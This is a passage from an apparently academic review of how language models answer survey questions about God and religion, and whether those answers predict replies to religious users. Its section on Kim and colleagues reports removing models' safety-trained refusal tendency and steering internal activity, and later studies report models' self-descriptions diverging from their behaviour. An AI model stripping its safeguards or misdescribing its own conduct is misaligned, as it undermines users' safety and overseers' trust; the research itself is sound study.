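The language of a prompt can suggest who is answering, even if the prompt doesn't say. In the text a model learned from, a question about God in Arabic is more likely to be answered by an Arabic speaker, and one in Swedish by a Swedish speaker. Researchers who translate a survey may therefore create a persona by accident.

The evidence on how much the language of the question matters is mixed and rarely separates religion from other subjects. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work covering 14 countries and languages in which asking in the local language did not bring answers into line with national surveys. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu of seven models, 64 countries and eight languages. Matching the language to the country improved the fit, but the improvement was modest compared with how much better the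 models fit Western countries than others.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compares models' language skills with their cultural alignment, using questions that include religion and morals. It describes a culture by the share of people who take the affirmative side of each question. This works for comparing majorities, but on a ten-point question about God, it would group a hesitant respondent who answers 6 with a fervent one who answers 10.

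A cleaner test would pair each language with a persona from a different country, for instance by asking in Arabic how a Swede would answer and in Swedish how an Egyptian would. If the answers follow the named country, the model is using the persona description, but if they follow the language, translating the question changes whose views the model expresses. The assistant's answer for itself should not change with the language, because the question is about the same AI system.

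### Belief in God after changes to the model

In their July 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues changed the models themselves instead of using persona prompts. They asked their three small models the same questions in three conditions. In the first, the models were unmodified. In the second, the researchers removed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, which comes from safety training. In the third, they left safety training in place and steered the models' internal activity towards a pattern associated with claiming to be conscious.

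Removing the effect of safety training raised the models' average belief in God from 4.58 to 4.81, and steering raised it to 5.01. The same changes raised the average for the 13 supernatural items from 1.20 to 1.63 and 2.11, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 3. On life after death, where −1 means no and +1 means yes, the models moved from −0.73 to −0.07 and +0.53, compared with +0.61 for Americans.

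The models differ widely in their answers about God, which the averages don't show. The table lists these answers beside the models' answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, to a question about whether they are conscious.

| Model and question | Unmodified | Safety effect removed | Steered towards consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, God (1–6) | 4.13 | 4.66 | 4.41 |
| Llama-3-8B, conscious (0–10) | 5.34 | 6.29 | 7.61 |
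| Gemma-2-2B, God | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, conscious | 1.88 | 7.56 | 7.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B, God | 4.55 | 4.82 | 5.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B, conscious | 0.00 | 0.15 | 5.98 |

Gemma-2-2B's stated belief in God never changed. About three quarters of the total rise under steering came from Gemma-2-9B. Kim and colleagues describe steering as having the larger effect across outcomes, but in Llama, steering raised stated belief in God less than removing the safety effect did.

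### Closer to human answers on 95 items

Kim and colleagues also took next-token readings on 95 General Social Survey items. Forty-two concern religion, and the others cover values, feelings, hope and freedom. To compare models with Americans, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k),

where p_k is the share of people who choose option *k* and q_k is the model's probability of choosing it. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. Across all the items it fell by 0.31 when the researchers removed the safety effect and by 0.83 when they steered the models. For the religion items alone, it fell by 0.22 and 0.83.

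Part of such a fall can come from a loss of confidence. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question and a model gives yes a probability of 1%. D is then about 2.09. If the model instead gives each answer 50%, D drops to 0.02, even though the model favors neither answer. Kim and colleagues smooth the distributions, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Reporting how spread out the models' answers were in each condition would show how much of the improvement comes from lost confidence.

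Some of the religion items also concern a human biography, such as how often the respondent attended services at the age of 11 or 12, whether they had a bar or bat mitzvah as a child, and whether they keep a religious object at home. An assistant can't match the human answers to these and also describe itself accurately. If a modified model's answers move closer to the human ones, it may have started answering as a person with a childhood rather than changed its religious outlook. Kim and colleagues treat more human-like answers as a benefit for alignment, but that is doubtful for these items.

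### What the God scores measured

The next-token reading for belief in God rose from +0.03 to +0.33 without the safety effect and to +0.52 with steering, compared with +0.58 for Americans. If the codes are evenly spaced, +0.58 corresponds to 4.95 on the six-point scale. The unmodified models' average of 4.58 is then 7% of the scale below the human average, while their next-token reading of +0.03 is 28% below. So the paper's two measures give a small and a large deficit in belief for safety training to explain. If the comparison is instead with Americans' 2022 average of 4.66, the steered models overshoot.

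The level of belief that 4.58 represents also depends on whether the models received the six-option item or the four-option one, which the supplement recodes to 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. That value would be slightly below the midpoint of 5 on the recoded scale but is well above the midpoint of 3.5 on the six-point scale.

Gemma-2-2B's average of exactly 5.00 in all three conditions suggests that the researchers used six options. A model can get this average on the six-point item by always choosing "believes, but has doubts". On the recoded scale, it would need a perfectly balanced mixture of answers in every condition. If the four options are simply numbered 1 to 4, an average of 5.00 is impossible.

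The printed wording may be left over from an earlier paper by the same team, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), which used the four-option item and the same recoding on the same three models. The next table shows how much belief in God rose in each paper when the researchers removed the safety effect.

| Model | Earlier paper, reasoning first (0–10) | Earlier paper, direct answer (0–10) | July paper (1–6) |
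|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +2.81 | +1.02 | +0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +6.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| All three | +2.94 | +0.43 | +0.23 |

In the earlier paper, Gemma-2-2B's answers shifted by more than half the scale when it reasoned before answering and did not shift when it answered directly. Gemma-2-9B's answers shifted only when it answered directly, and that shift was not statistically significant. Which models safety training appears to affect therefore depends on whether they reason first.

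The July results look more like the direct answers, yet the prompt in the July supplement includes an instruction to reason step by step. The supplement also labels each model's scores "mean expected value", which could mean an average of written answers or a next-token calculation. The table that starts from 4.50 also gives different rises, 0.33 and 0.37 instead of 0.23 and 0.43. The published material doesn't explain these differences, but the exact prompts and raw answers behind each figure probably would.

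### Suppressed religion or a denied inner life

Kim and colleagues interpret the rise in stated belief as a sign that safety training suppresses spiritual belief. If the rise is real, training might have made the models more reluctant to affirm religious claims in particular, or it might have taught them to deny having beliefs, feelings or experiences. That denial might then extend to any item that begins "Do you believe". In the second case, the model could still explain and defend religious ideas as well as before, and would only avoid claiming them as its own.

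Some results favour the second account. Steering towards claims of consciousness involved no religious content, yet it raised the average for belief in God. It also moved answers on feelings and answers on religion closer to human answers by about the same amount. But the results for individual models don't fit a simple version of this account. With the safety effect removed, Gemma-2-2B went from mostly denying consciousness to mostly claiming it, but its belief in God stayed at 5.00. Gemma-2-9B still denied consciousness almost completely, but its belief in God rose. With only three models and one item, neither pattern is strong evidence.

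In their earlier paper, Kim and colleagues located the refusal mechanism using 260 harmful requests, 97.7% of which received the lowest possible rating for treating an AI as if it had a mind. They conclude that training against malicious use suppressed talk of minds as a side effect. But they chose these requests from existing test collections, so the requests are not evidence of what Google and Meta used in training. The companies may well have trained the models separately to deny being conscious.

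Another possible explanation is that the changes made the models more willing to affirm almost anything. Under steering, belief in vampires rose from 0.84 to 2.12, just above "probably does exist", and vampires, witches and werewolves showed the largest increases of the 13 supernatural items. When rating how far various things have minds of their own, intentions or emotions, the steered models gave humans 7.11 out of 10, natural things such as mountains and the ocean 6.99, and technology such as cars and television sets 6.82. Americans gave technology 1.86, and the unmodified models gave it 1.88. The steered models had lost a distinction that people make between humans and technology, and their higher score for God may be part of the same change.

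A short set of statements could help distinguish the three explanations. The table shows how agreement with them should change when researchers remove the effect of safety training.

| Statement | Training suppressed religion | Training taught denial of an inner life | Models affirm more of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| "God exists" | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| "God does not exist" | Falls | Little change | Rises |
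| "I enjoy music" | Little change | Rises | Rises |
| "Perpetual motion machines exist" | Little change | Little change | Rises |

Asking the model to answer as a devout Catholic would be a further test. Such a persona has an inner life, so training the assistant to deny its own should leave the persona's answers mostly unchanged. If safety training also makes the persona less devout, and removing the training's effect restores the devotion without raising agreement with unrelated statements, then it is more likely that the training suppresses religion specifically.

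The most direct experiment would be to train one copy of a model only to refuse harmful requests and another only to deny having feelings and beliefs, then give both the same religion items. If stated religious belief fell only in the second copy, the denial of feelings and beliefs would be the better explanation. If it fell in the first copy while that copy's answers about its own feelings stayed the same, safety training would have affected the religion answers more directly.

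## Whether survey answers predict what a model writes to users

Someone with diabetes might ask a chatbot whether to keep the Ramadan fast. The model's survey rating of the importance of God, which she doesn't see, matters to her and to the developers who decide how the model should answer her only if it helps predict the reply. Economists have long compared stated preferences (what people say they prefer) with revealed preferences (what they choose). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states when asked a general question with its decisions in concrete cases.

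### Three kinds of prediction

The claim that a religiosity survey predicts behaviour can mean at least three things:

- **Between models:** a model that rates God as more important gives more religious replies than a model that rates God as less important.
- **Within a model:** if a model's survey answers put kindness above tradition, so do its replies.
- **For one matching request:** a model that says it would advise a sick user not to fast gives that advice when such a user asks.

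A survey can correctly predict which values a model expresses most often without predicting which model expresses a given value most often. Suppose three models all score 6 for kindness but score 2, 3 and 4 for tradition. In their replies to users, all three express kindness far more often than tradition, as the survey predicts. But the model that scored 4 for tradition may still express it least often of the three, in which case a developer who used the survey to choose the most traditional model would choose the wrong one.

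### Questionnaires against 520 possible replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's survey answers predict what the same model writes to users. Eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, completed two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which contain 40 and 21 short descriptions of people. Each model rated how much each person was like it, and the ratings gave scores for ten values, including benevolence, power and tradition. The researchers presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results.

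The behavioural measure used 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the American advice column Dear Abby. Each query had five possible replies, 520 in all. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking and had also completed the shorter questionnaire. A reply counted as expressing a value if people who scored higher on that value tended to identify more with the reply, with a correlation of at least 0.30.

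The models did not write anything in this part of the experiment. The researchers computed how probable each model found each reply,

log P(reply) = Σ log p(tᵢ),

where p(tᵢ) is again the probability of the *i*-th token given the text before it. For each value, they averaged these figures over the replies that express it, first within each query and then across queries. This gave every model a second ranking of the ten values, to compare with the rankings from the questionnaires.

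The two questionnaires had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with each other. The longer one correlated with the ranking from replies at only 0.31, and the shorter one at 0.28. The results varied widely by model, and the longer questionnaire's correlation with the replies was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B but −0.08 for Qwen3-30B. Personality tests did no better. Two of them correlated with each other at 0.77, but with the replies at 0.26 and 0.11.

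### Religion within "Tradition"

Only one of the 40 descriptions is about religion. It begins "Religious belief is important to them" and counts towards the tradition score, along with descriptions of people who are content with what they have, keep up old customs or are modest. An atheist who is modest and keeps up old customs could therefore get a fairly high score. The replies also provide little evidence, because only ten queries have a reply that expresses tradition, compared with 45 for power.

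Song and colleagues publish scores that let us examine tradition separately. The table gives its rank among the ten values for each model, with 1 as the strongest.

| Model | Rank in the 40-item questionnaire | Rank in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 8 (tied) | 5 (tied) |
| Gemma3-27B | 6 (tied) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 (tied) | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8 | 7 |
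| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 | 9 |

For the three largest Qwen models, the questionnaire and reply ranks are within two places of each other. GPT-OSS-20B has by far the most traditional questionnaire profile, but tradition comes only seventh in its replies, while Gemma3-27B moves from the middle on the questionnaire to second place in its replies. Each reply score is based on only ten queries, so chance may explain some of these shifts. These results don't directly test the question about God, but a researcher relying on the questionnaire would have misjudged how traditional several of these models are.

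### Questions that reveal what they measure

The models answered the questionnaires consistently. On the longer questionnaire, the value a description belongs to explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% when the researchers assigned the values at random. For the models' replies to users, it explained about 4%, no better than chance.

Song and colleagues suggest that this consistency arises because models can identify what the questionnaire items measure. When they asked models whether an item measured a particular value, the average F1 score was 0.69 for the longer questionnaire but only 0.09 for the queries with their replies. If a model can identify four items as measuring benevolence, it can give all four the answer expected of a helpful assistant, regardless of what it tends to write elsewhere.

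To test this, the researchers rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious. The personality item "is talkative", for instance, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". For personality, the share of variation explained by the trait then fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. For values, it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five models (p = 0.078), so the evidence there is suggestive at best. The rewriting also did little to disguise the values, which models still recognised with an F1 score of 0.63, down from 0.70.

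The religious item shows how hard it can be to disguise an item's subject. The new version describes a person who attends services every week, keeps fasts and prays before big decisions. Its subject is as plain as before, and it now measures practice instead of belief. Rewording probably can't hide the subject of a survey about God.

Less obvious wording raised the agreement between questionnaire answers and replies from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for personality. Items that describe concrete conduct may therefore predict replies better than general statements about what matters.

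Post-training seems to contribute to the consistency. In four pairs of models with and without post-training, it raised the share of variation explained by the value from 42% to 61% on the original items, but left it at 45% on the rewritten ones. With post-training, scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in the replies they rose in seven and fell in five.

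### Personas that change the survey but not the replies

Song and colleagues also told seven of the models to answer as a man or a woman, a young or a very old person, someone on the political right or left, or someone with or without a university degree. They compared the resulting shifts in the ten values with how the same groups differ from the general population in the European Social Survey. The match averaged 0.60 for the longer questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation.

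The published figures suggest that telling a model to play a persona changed which replies were probable, but that the choice of persona made little difference. On the same scale, the shifts in replies for the right-wing and left-wing personas match each other at about 0.92, and those for men and women at 0.93. Real left-wing and right-wing Europeans differ in roughly opposite directions, so the shift resembled one group and not the other.

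The experiment had no religious persona. If the pattern holds for religion, a model told to be a devout Catholic would rate God as a 10 but might advise users much as it would without the instruction. A religious persona may also be easier to notice in free writing, where the model can mention prayer or scripture, than in its preferences among replies that someone else wrote.

### Objections to the reply measure

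A model might assign a low probability to all five supplied replies and write something quite different. To check this, Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every query, then ranked these together with the five supplied ones by probability. The best supplied reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, but for both Gemma models the median was 11. This means that for at least half of the queries, all ten of the Gemma model's own replies were more probable than any supplied one. The Gemma models' value rankings are therefore based largely on differences between replies they would rarely write.

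Reply length also matters, because each additional token lowers a reply's total probability. Suppose a 50-token reply has an average log-probability of −1 per token and a 100-token reply has an average of −0.8. Their totals are −50 and −80, so the short reply ranks higher even though the long one has the higher average. When the researchers switched from totals to per-token averages, agreement between the questionnaires and the replies fell from 0.31 to −0.04 and from 0.28 to −0.16.

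Both scoring rules support the main conclusion that the questionnaires agree with each other much better than with the replies. But it isn't clear that the questionnaires and replies are positively linked, since the sign of the link depends on whether replies are scored by total or average log-probability. The total is closer to behaviour because it measures how likely the model is to write the whole reply, while the average removes the advantage that shorter replies have regardless of the values they express.

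The human ratings offer a partial check on whether questionnaires and replies also measure different things in people. People identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profile. The link was statistically clear (p = 0.001) but tiny, with a partial correlation of 0.06 for values. This result concerns how people rate single replies, not what they would write, so it gives no human counterpart to the figure of 0.31. But it shows that the replies contain some information about values, which makes it harder to blame the weak result for models on the replies used.

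### Comparisons that include newer models

Song and colleagues used only open models because their method requires access to token probabilities. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to compare ten models, including the commercial models Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, with 47 people. The models and people completed the 40-item questionnaire, then responded to dilemmas taken from Reddit by choosing among four courses of action, each expressing a different value.

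A model's questionnaire profile correlated with its choices at 0.32 on average, close to what Song and colleagues found with their first scoring rule. For the people, the correlation was 0.41. The link between stated values and choices is therefore weak in people too, and a survey of people may predict their behavior less well than its users assume.

The ten models also made almost the same choices. The value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. If models behave this similarly, a survey that ranks them has very little difference in behavior to predict. However, the dilemmas allowed only four actions, and models could differ slightly in how often they chose tradition without lowering a correlation over ten values by much.

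People notice differences between models in their free replies. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. This addresses the complaint that questionnaires fail only because they use human concepts. He gave the items to 25 models and compared the scores with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies.

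Across five traits, the average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings of them was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were informative, since people and model judges agreed on the differences between models at 0.51. People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, but those ratings correlated at −0.14 with self-reported caution. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

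Contreras's study also shows a risk of using model judges for this kind of test. On a trait that combines adapting to users and engaging with them, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' scores but at only 0.18 with people's scores. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The same could happen if model judges decided whether a reply treats a religious user well.

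Survey answers can fail to predict behavior even when the questions closely match the situations tested. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derives its test scenarios from the questionnaire statements, and reports that 25 models' answers to the questionnaire often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered questions about their typical conduct, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. Their answers only partly matched what they most often did when carrying out tasks.

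The test closest to religion may be in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which covers sexism, racism and "purity", a moral concern with the sacred and the degrading. The scores correlated with each other as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism. But for all three tests, the correlations between scores and behaviour on related tasks were negative or weakly positive.

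### Where stated intentions do match behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026) found that models' answers matched their behavior better when the questions asked about specific intentions. They note that broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. So they asked 11 models whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether they were cautious, and then had the models play the game. Other tasks measured honesty about confidence, giving in to social pressure, and implicit bias.

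When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation over the first three tasks was 0.40, within the usual range for people. It was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for social pressure and 0.22 for the card game. Personality traits had almost no predictive value under the same conditions. Each correlation compares one model with itself under different settings and instructions, so these results don't show which of several models is the most honest. Average correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

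In a shared conversation, however, the model's earlier answers can influence what it does next. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between stated answers and behaviour collapsed for social pressure. It remained for some other tasks, notably implicit bias, where the model's behaviour barely changed between conversations. But the link for implicit bias was negative. Within one conversation, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers (−0.59).

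Users who ask about fasting don't give the model a survey first, so religiosity scores should be tested against replies from separate conversations. The results also suggest using items closer to the behaviour in question, such as "How would you answer a sick user who wants to keep a fast?" rather than "How important is God in your life?" It is uncertain whether the closer item would predict the reply, since questions matched to the behaviour did poorly elsewhere, and a researcher could simply send the user's request instead.

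### How little 20 models can show

Studies that compare models have small samples, because the unit is the model and not the answer. Suppose a researcher gives 20 models a religiosity survey, rates their replies to religious users, and finds a correlation of 0.30. The usual 95% interval comes from

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3),

which the researcher then converts back to a correlation. With *r* = 0.30 and *n* = 20, *z* is 0.31 ± 0.48, and the interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. The data would fit a weak negative relationship, none at all, or one strong enough to be useful in choosing a model.

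| Independent models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 44 | 0.00 to 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |

Asking each model 1,000 times instead of 100 makes its score more precise but does not increase the number of models in the sample. Two versions from one company are also not independent cases if they share training data and methods. If the 20 models were ten pairs of near-copies, the row for ten models would be more accurate.

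The formula's interval can be too narrow even with 25 models. In Contreras's study, the best result was a correlation of 0.40 for wordiness, and the formula's interval just excludes zero. Contreras resampled the models many times and got an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, which includes zero. He also left out each developer's models in turn to check that no result depended on a single company.

Unreliable measurements weaken the observed correlation further. It equals the true correlation multiplied by

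√(reliability of the survey × reliability of the behaviour measure).

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.30. A weak correlation in a small study with a single version of the God question is therefore poor evidence that no link exists.

### A study of religiosity scores and religious users

No published study appears to correlate models' religiosity scores with how the same models treat religious users. Liu and colleagues' hate-speech test comes closest, but recognising abuse is a different task from advising a believer. Such a study could be designed fairly directly from the problems above.

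It would need at least 40 models from as many developers as possible. The models would answer questions about God and religious authority as AI systems, in several wordings and both option orders, and the researchers would leave out the prayer item and count refusals separately. In new conversations, the models would then reply freely to requests such as these:

| Request | What raters record |
|---|---|
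| A Muslim user with diabetes asks whether to fast during Ramadan | Whether the reply covers religious exemptions as well as medical risks |
| A user asks for a prayer for a dying parent | Whether the model writes it, and whether it adds unwanted caveats |
| A Catholic user describes doubts about God | Whether the reply pushes the user towards or away from faith |
| A user considers moving from one religion to another, and a second user considers the reverse | How much more encouraging one reply is than the other |
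| A user describes an everyday moral dilemma without mentioning religion | Whether the reply mentions religious considerations |

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) uses the pair of conversion requests. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) offers a human standard for the everyday dilemmas, because 1,125 people rated how relevant religion was to each of its questions. Raters from inside and outside the religions concerned would score the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would use model judges only where they agreed with the human raters.

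The researchers would have to state a separate prediction for each outcome in advance. A high God score might predict more mentions of religion in responses to everyday dilemmas. It is much less clear that it would predict better advice about fasting, which depends on knowledge and tact, or equal treatment of two religions. Combining the outcomes into one measure of "religious behaviour" would repeat the mistake of combining belief, prayer and authority into one scale.

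The survey would also need to be compared with simpler ways of predicting what a model writes. Reading ten replies from each model to similar requests takes little time and may predict its other replies better than any questionnaire. A religiosity score is useful for predicting replies only if it improves on that prediction, or on one based only on the model's developer and size.

An experiment on individual models could complement the comparison. Kim and colleagues have already changed the internal activity of three models to produce versions that differ in their stated belief in God. Sending each version the same requests from religious users would show whether the replies change along with the survey answers. This wouldn't require 40 models, because each modified model would be compared with its own original, but it also wouldn't show whether the survey can rank models from different developers.

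## How models respond to religious users and questions of faith

People send ChatGPT more than 70 million requests about religion every week, according to an analysis that OpenAI published on October 8, 2026. The analysis covers September 2025 to September 2026. The table matches each type of request with the closest survey items. Its figures come from RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week* and Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*.

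| Type of request | Requests per week | Closest survey item | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying religious texts | 22 million | None | An explanation of a passage |
| Practices, holidays and observance | 16 million | "How often do you pray?" | The rules or customs of a tradition |
| Beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance | 16 million | "How important is God in your life?" | Information, comfort or advice |

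The largest group of requests concerns religious texts, which survey items on belief, practice and authority don't cover. Nearly half of the requests about Christianity are about Bible passages, and another 13% are about worship, preaching and church customs. Surveys measure how often respondents pray, but users who ask about prayer more likely want to know how or when to do it.

About 45% of the requests concern Islam and 34% Christianity, followed by Hinduism (4%), Judaism (2%) and Buddhism (1%). These percentages describe topics rather than users, so an atheist student's question about Ramadan counts under Islam. OpenAI says people use AI to deepen their understanding of their faith, "not to replace it", but the topic of a request doesn't show whether the user also spoke to an imam or a pastor.

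Religion's share of chatbot use is hard to estimate. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so 70 million religious requests a week would be 0.4% of messages. Douglas Jacoby's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, a repost of an article from The Economist, puts the share at roughly 5% in a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The two estimates use different data and probably different definitions of a religious request.

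### How often replies mention religion

Many users ask about grief, marriage or guilt without mentioning religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* tests whether models' answers mention it anyway. The researchers, most of them from four religiously affiliated American universities, asked 27 models 150 questions, including "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "What happens after we die?" They used no system prompt (standing instructions a developer can place before a conversation), and nothing in the questions identified the user as religious.

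Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the 27 models, scored the religious content of every reply, including its own, from 0 to 4. The researchers counted any score above 0 as a mention, so a single reference to prayer or a priest was enough. The average mention rate was 0.084, or about one reply in twelve. Most models were close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often.

The researchers also had 1,125 Americans rate whether they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was around 3 ("maybe"). Ratings rose with respondents' religiosity, but even non-religious people gave moderate ones. CEFE-AI's *Multi-University Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), the press release from the consortium behind the study, says that most respondents expected religious perspectives, which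 is a stronger claim than an average of "maybe".

Participants were told to imagine "ethical, moral or religious questions" coming up "between two ordinary people". Their ratings therefore describe what Americans expect of a friend or neighbour, and Americans may expect something else from a chatbot. Expecting a reference to God is also different from wanting one. The word "religious" in the instructions may have raised the ratings slightly.

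### How the choice of questions affects the gap

The 150 questions are not a random sample of everyday moral questions. Most come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers extracted about 1.2 million possible questions and had a model keep only those for which a strong answer would probably need to include religion or spirituality. Further filtering by GPT-5 and by hand left 205, and the researchers added 138 from faith communities and partner universities. From these 343, they kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' replies.

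Selecting the 150 questions with the largest mismatch makes the models score lower on the benchmark than on the full set. Suppose people rate all 343 questions "maybe", and the models mention religion in response to 100 of them. The models' overall rate would be 29%, but the 150 selected questions would all come from the other 243, so their rate on the benchmark would be zero.

Selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. Its results section reports more mentions of religion for questions about grief and happiness and fewer for questions about meaning and personal ethics. The discussion and abstract report nearly the opposite, with more mentions for abstract questions about death and truth than for grief or marriage. The discussion uses category names that do not appear in the list for the 150 questions, so it may describe the full set of questions. If models mentioned religion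 when asked about death and people expected them to, those questions had a small mismatch and would have dropped out of the benchmark.

The correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour, which was 0.257, avoids this problem because it covers all 343 questions. With that many questions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.35, so models do mention religion somewhat more often where people expect it, although the researchers call expectations and behaviour "largely uncorrelated". Expectations account for about 7% of the variation in the models' behaviour (0.257² = 0.066). The correlation may be low partly because people's average ratings hardly varied from one type of question to another, which leaves little variation for the models' behaviour to correlate with.

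Each model answered each question once, because informal trials had suggested that repeated runs gave the same result. Even so, a different set of 150 similar questions would give a somewhat different score. For a model with a true rate of 8.4%, the standard error is

√(0.084 × 0.916 / 150) = 0.023,

so its score could easily fall anywhere between 4% and 13%. Differences of a few points between models mean little.

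The study shows that current models seldom mention religion when answering these questions. The size of the gap between models and people is less certain, because the survey measured people's expectations rather than their own answers. For a direct comparison, researchers could have people answer the same questions in writing and count how often the answers mention God, prayer or clergy.

### Advice on changing religion

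In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, every simulated user tells the model that they have belonged to one religion their entire life and now feel "drawn toward" another, then asks what it thinks. The researchers used 14 affiliations: Catholic, Evangelical Protestant, Mainline Protestant, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, Sunni, Shiite, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Bahá'í, atheist and agnostic. Each direction of a switch counts separately, which makes 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs. Twenty models responded to every pair, for a total of 3,640 replies.

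GPT 5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. For an affiliation *r*, J_r is the average rating of replies to users who want to join it, and L_r is the average for users who want to leave it. The asymmetry of a model is

Asymmetry = (1/R) Σ |J_r − L_r|,

where R is the number of affiliations.

In an invented example with three affiliations, a model's replies receive these ratings: A to B, 4; A to C, 3; B to A, 5; B to C, 3; C to A, 5; C to B, 5.

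| Affiliation | Joining (J) | Leaving (L) | J − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The asymmetry is (1.5 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.33. The model favours A and disfavours C.

The differences in the last column add up to zero because every reply counts once towards joining and once towards leaving. A model that favours one affiliation must therefore disfavour at least one other. It may still encourage people to join the disfavoured one, but less than it encourages people to leave it.

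Chance alone also makes the asymmetry positive, since the formula ignores the signs of the differences. With 14 affiliations, each J and each L is an average of 13 replies. If an even-handed model's ratings varied by a standard deviation of one point for unrelated reasons, its J and L would still differ by about 0.3 on average, so it is unsurprising that every model showed some asymmetry. Better evidence comes from repeated tests, including ten runs for six of the models, in which the patterns recurred.

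Averaged over all 20 models, the most favoured affiliations were Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh, and the least favoured were Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. The paper's appendix shows all 20 models favouring Catholicism and disfavouring the Jehovah's Witnesses. On nine of the 14 affiliations, however, the models did not broadly agree. Buddhism averaged close to even, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others strongly disfavoured it.

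The religions involved accounted for 30.2% of the variation in ratings and the choice of model for 14.8%. Another 21.1% came from interactions between the two, meaning models treated the same religions differently. The researchers think such large differences between models are unlikely to come from the original training text alone, and conclude that post-training plays a crucial role. This is plausible, but the companies also use different training text. Comparing models before and after post-training would test this more directly.

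On average, Claude models discouraged people from changing religion, whatever the direction, while all the other models tended to encourage it. The researchers suggest this encouragement may come from a general tendency to agree with users. If so, part of the apparent openness to conversion is the conversational equivalent of acquiescence in surveys. Grok 4.20 had by far the highest asymmetry, and for every affiliation, more than 20% of its replies were strongly worded (rated 1, 2, 6 or 7).

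### Rewording the request, and whether symmetry is fair

To check the effect of wording, the researchers varied three features of the request: whether the user had "decided" to convert or felt drawn to it, whether the old religion had been a central part of the user's life, and whether the user mentioned that their family would support any choice. The ratings changed, but each affiliation stayed in roughly the same place relative to the others.

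This small check used three models, one of which (Gemini 2.5 Pro) was not in the main study, and four affiliations: Catholic, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and Jewish. Three of these were among the most clearly favoured or disfavoured, so a modest shift would not have changed their order much. The check provides less evidence about affiliations near the middle, such as Hinduism or Islam.

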